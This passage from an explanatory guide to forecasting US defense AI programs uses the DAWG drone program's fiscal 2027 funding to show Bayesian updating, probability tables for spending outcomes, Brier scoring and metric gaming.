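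Forecasts for single industries need more caution. Firms in professional services and finance underestimated their growth in the latest BEA comparison, but Goldschlag puts the standard errors for industry rates at about 1 to 3 percentage points, so some of the apparent mistakes may be sampling noise.

### Multiyear defense plans

The Pentagon also forecasts its own spending in the future years defense program, a five-year plan that starts with the year of the budget request. Only the first year is a request for money. The other four are not binding, because Congress appropriates one year at a time and the Pentagon can rewrite the plan before the next budget.

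The Congressional Budget Office regularly estimates what these plans would cost if programs ran over budget as they have in the past. Its totals generally exceed the Pentagon's, which suggests that the plans understate costs. For an AI program, it is more useful to know how often programs receive the amount planned for them, which these estimates don't measure.

An analyst can check this for a group of similar programs by comparing the later-year figures in an old justification book with what the programs received. Suppose the book planned $100 million each for three drone programs, and three years later they received $150 million, $90 million and nothing. Together they received 80 percent of the planned amount, so the plan was a respectable forecast of total funding but badly wrong for two of the three programs.

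DAWG is an extreme case. A 2026 forecast that its budget would hold steady would be wrong by a factor of more than four, even if Congress settles on the House's figure, the lower of the two.

The Senate Appropriations Committee wants the five-year plan to show stable funding, and has urged the military services to stop "dramatically changing" their procurement requests from year to year. This suggests that the plans are unreliable. A multiyear contract is a firmer commitment because the government agrees to buy the product for several years. But the committee advises against such contracts for products without a mature design or proven production, which probably rules out most new AI systems.

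### Combining signals

Suppose an analyst gives a prototype a 10 percent chance of being in routine use within three years, close to the 13 percent that DIU's history suggests for programs of record. If the military then places a follow-on order, how much should the analyst raise the estimate?

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In its simplest form, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the system is going to reach routine use than if it isn't. For example, if a system has a 10 percent chance of reaching routine use, its odds are 1 to 9. If a follow-on order is six times more likely for a system that will reach routine use than for one that won't, an order raises the odds to 6 to 9, which is a probability of 6/15, or 40 percent.

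Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such prototypes, 100 will reach routine use. Suppose the military places follow-on orders for 60 percent of those 100 and 10 percent of the other 900. Then 150 systems will have orders, 60 from the first group and 90 from the second, so 40 percent of the systems with orders will reach routine use.

The lack of an order is also evidence. If an order should have come by now and hasn't, the system is one of the remaining 850, of which only 40 will succeed, so its chance of success falls to about 5 percent.

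The 60 and 10 percent figures are assumptions. DIU's data can't replace them because DIU counts the follow-on contract as success and doesn't report how many products are in routine use. A likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 6 would give 25 percent, and a ratio of 12 would give 57 percent. An analyst should publish the ratio with the result so that readers can substitute their own.

The supplier then issues a press release about the order. If the supplier announces every order it wins, the release is just as likely before a failure as before a success. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the estimate stays at 40 percent. An analyst who counts the release as a second signal and multiplies by six again wrongly gets odds of 36 to 9, or 80 percent. The release would change the estimate only if it contained new information, such as the number of soldiers already using the system.

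Overlap is often harder to spot. A budget line, a contract and a set of job ads may all follow from one official's decision to back a program. Each still adds some evidence, because it confirms that the decision survived another step, but its likelihood ratio has to assume that the analyst already knows about the others. Usage logs from ordinary units would overlap much less with the order. If, even when the order is known, such logs are three times as likely in a program that will succeed as in one that will fail, they raise the odds of success from 6:9 to 18:9, or 67 percent.

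### DAWG's spending to September 2027

Forecasting a sum of money takes a slightly different method, because the answer can fall anywhere in a wide range. Take the amount that the Pentagon will obligate for DAWG from fiscal 2027 money by September 30, 2027, when the fiscal year ends. A simple forecast could start from these assumptions:

- DAWG gets about $4 billion in regular appropriations, the likely total in the Senate draft.
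- The Pentagon obligates 80 percent of it by the deadline.
- There is a 20 percent chance that Congress also grants the roughly $53 billion requested through reconciliation.
- The Pentagon obligates at most half of the reconciliation money by the deadline, going by its pace with the 2025 act.

The regular money is $3.2 billion. The reconciliation money would add up to $26.5 billion, for a total of $29.7 billion. An 80 percent chance of $3.2 billion and a 20 percent chance of $29.7 billion give a mean of $8.5 billion. But the most likely result is $3.2 billion, and on these assumptions DAWG would not obligate anything close to $8.5 billion in either case. A supplier that built a factory for the mean would have too much capacity in the first case and too little in the second.

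#### Updating the inputs

By early December 2026, the first three assumptions look too generous. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reports that House Republicans call the $350 billion package dead on arrival without spending cuts to pay for it, and they lose control of the House in January. President Trump urged the Senate on November 12 to move the package "IMMEDIATELY", but the House had adopted even its much smaller budget resolution by only two votes, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, still calls reconciliation an "option", so the chance isn't zero, but 2 percent seems more reasonable than 20.

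The $4 billion is only a committee's draft. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $1 billion for DAWG, and a compromise could fall anywhere between the two. Congress could also extend the stopgap for the whole year, as it did for fiscal 2025. That would keep DAWG's funding at about its 2026 level unless Congress made an exception. The White House has asked for additional defense money in the next stopgap, according to Trapnell.

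If Congress settles the regular budget in February or March, the Pentagon will have about six or seven months to commit the new money. Research money usually lasts two years, so it won't need to hurry. The table therefore assumes 65 percent instead of 80. Its probabilities are also judgments:

| Outcome for fiscal 2027 | Probability | Money available | Share obligated | Obligated by September 2027 |
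|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate figure | 35% | $4 billion | 65% | $2.6 billion |
| Compromise | 25% | $2.5 billion | 65% | $1.6 billion |
| House figure | 20% | $1 billion | 65% | $0.65 billion |
| Stopgap all year | 18% | $0.23 billion | 90% | $0.2 billion |
| Regular money plus the full reconciliation request | 2% | About $56 billion | 50% | About $28 billion |

The mean is now about $2.0 billion, less than a quarter of the original forecast. The most likely single outcome is $2.6 billion, and the median is $1.6 billion. More than a quarter of the mean still comes from the bottom row, which has a 2% chance. Moving 15 percentage points of probability from the year-long stopgap to the Senate figure would raise the mean by only about $0.4 billion.

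DAWG could also get money from cuts to other weapons. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that Emil Michael said in June that the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect spending on cheap drones if reconciliation failed. The table gives this no weight, because the Pentagon had only said it would consider cuts, and Congress would still have to approve a transfer. A formal request to move the money would be a good reason to revise the table.

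### Writing and scoring the question

A forecasting question should be specific enough that two people looking at the same records in 2027 would agree on the answer. By that standard, "By September 30, 2027, will Congress have appropriated more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027 under program element 0604539D8Z?" is a better question than "Will the Pentagon take autonomous weapons seriously?" The estimates above imply a 62 percent chance that Congress will have appropriated that much.

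The question still needs rules for a few awkward cases. The Senate committee says it has spread its drone funds across the military services, so the writer has to decide whether DAWG money in an Army or Navy line counts. Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, whose start-up money depends on the same doubtful reconciliation bill, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. If the command took over DAWG's work, the code might disappear, so the question should specify whether to follow the money to a new one. The writer should also name the document that will settle the answer. Appropriations are easier to use here than obligations because the tables accompanying the act list them by line. Before asking about obligations, the writer should check that somebody will publish them for that code.

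The usual way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A 62 percent forecast scores 0.14 if the answer is yes and 0.38 if it is no. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Double counting evidence worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose ten prototypes get follow-on orders and four of them reach routine use. The analyst who gave each a 40 percent chance averages 0.24. The analyst who also counted the press releases and said 80 percent averages 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 from saying 50 percent every time.

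One result proves little about a forecaster, since events given a 2 percent chance do occasionally happen. Scores become informative only over dozens of questions, and only when compared with those of a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues". For sums of money, forecasters can give probabilities for several thresholds. The original forecast implied a 20 percent chance that DAWG's obligations will exceed $10 billion, and the updated one implies 2 percent. If the obligations don't exceed that amount, the two forecasts will score 0.04 and 0.0004 respectively.

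### When the measure stops working

A measure that predicts well can stop doing so once people's budgets or promotions depend on it. A target for weekly GenAI.mil users, for example, would tempt commanders to order everyone to log in. Technology companies that rank staff by token use have already had this problem.

Records that are expensive to fake are safer to forecast. One example is a renewal paid from the users' regular budget, because an office that renews a tool for show has less money for something it needs. It also helps to keep a second measure that nobody has an incentive to inflate. For example, an auditor could check a random sample of finished reports each quarter to estimate what share the staff wrote with AI. If weekly logins double but that share stays flat, the extra logins probably don't represent much work.

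Rapid progress in AI can make old base rates too low. DIU's record comes mostly from prototypes it funded before 2024, many of them not AI. Base rates drawn from other technologies can also be too low. Goldschlag notes that the share of employed American adults using a computer at work took 13 years to rise from about 25 to 50 percent. About 41 percent of the labor force was using generative AI three years after ChatGPT came out.

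Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, point out that forecasts of AI's economic effects combine a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a forecast of how far it will spread. Forecasters can estimate the two separately. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that AI will be able to process an agency's benefit claims reliably by 2028. If it can, there is a 50 percent chance that the agency will use it routinely by then. If it can't, the chance is 5 percent. The overall chance of routine use is therefore 36.5 percent. If a new model then passes the agency's tests, the forecast should rise to 50 percent and no further, because the tests don't measure the agency's budget, security approvals or staff.

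Progress in AI can also make a measure of adoption obsolete. An agency where 1,000 people use a chatbot every day might replace it with agents that 50 people supervise. Its count of daily users would fall by 95 percent even though AI was doing more of the work. Forecasters should therefore review long-running questions regularly, perhaps every six months, and write a rule in advance for when to replace the measure. Otherwise they will be tempted to switch to whichever measure makes their earlier forecast look right.
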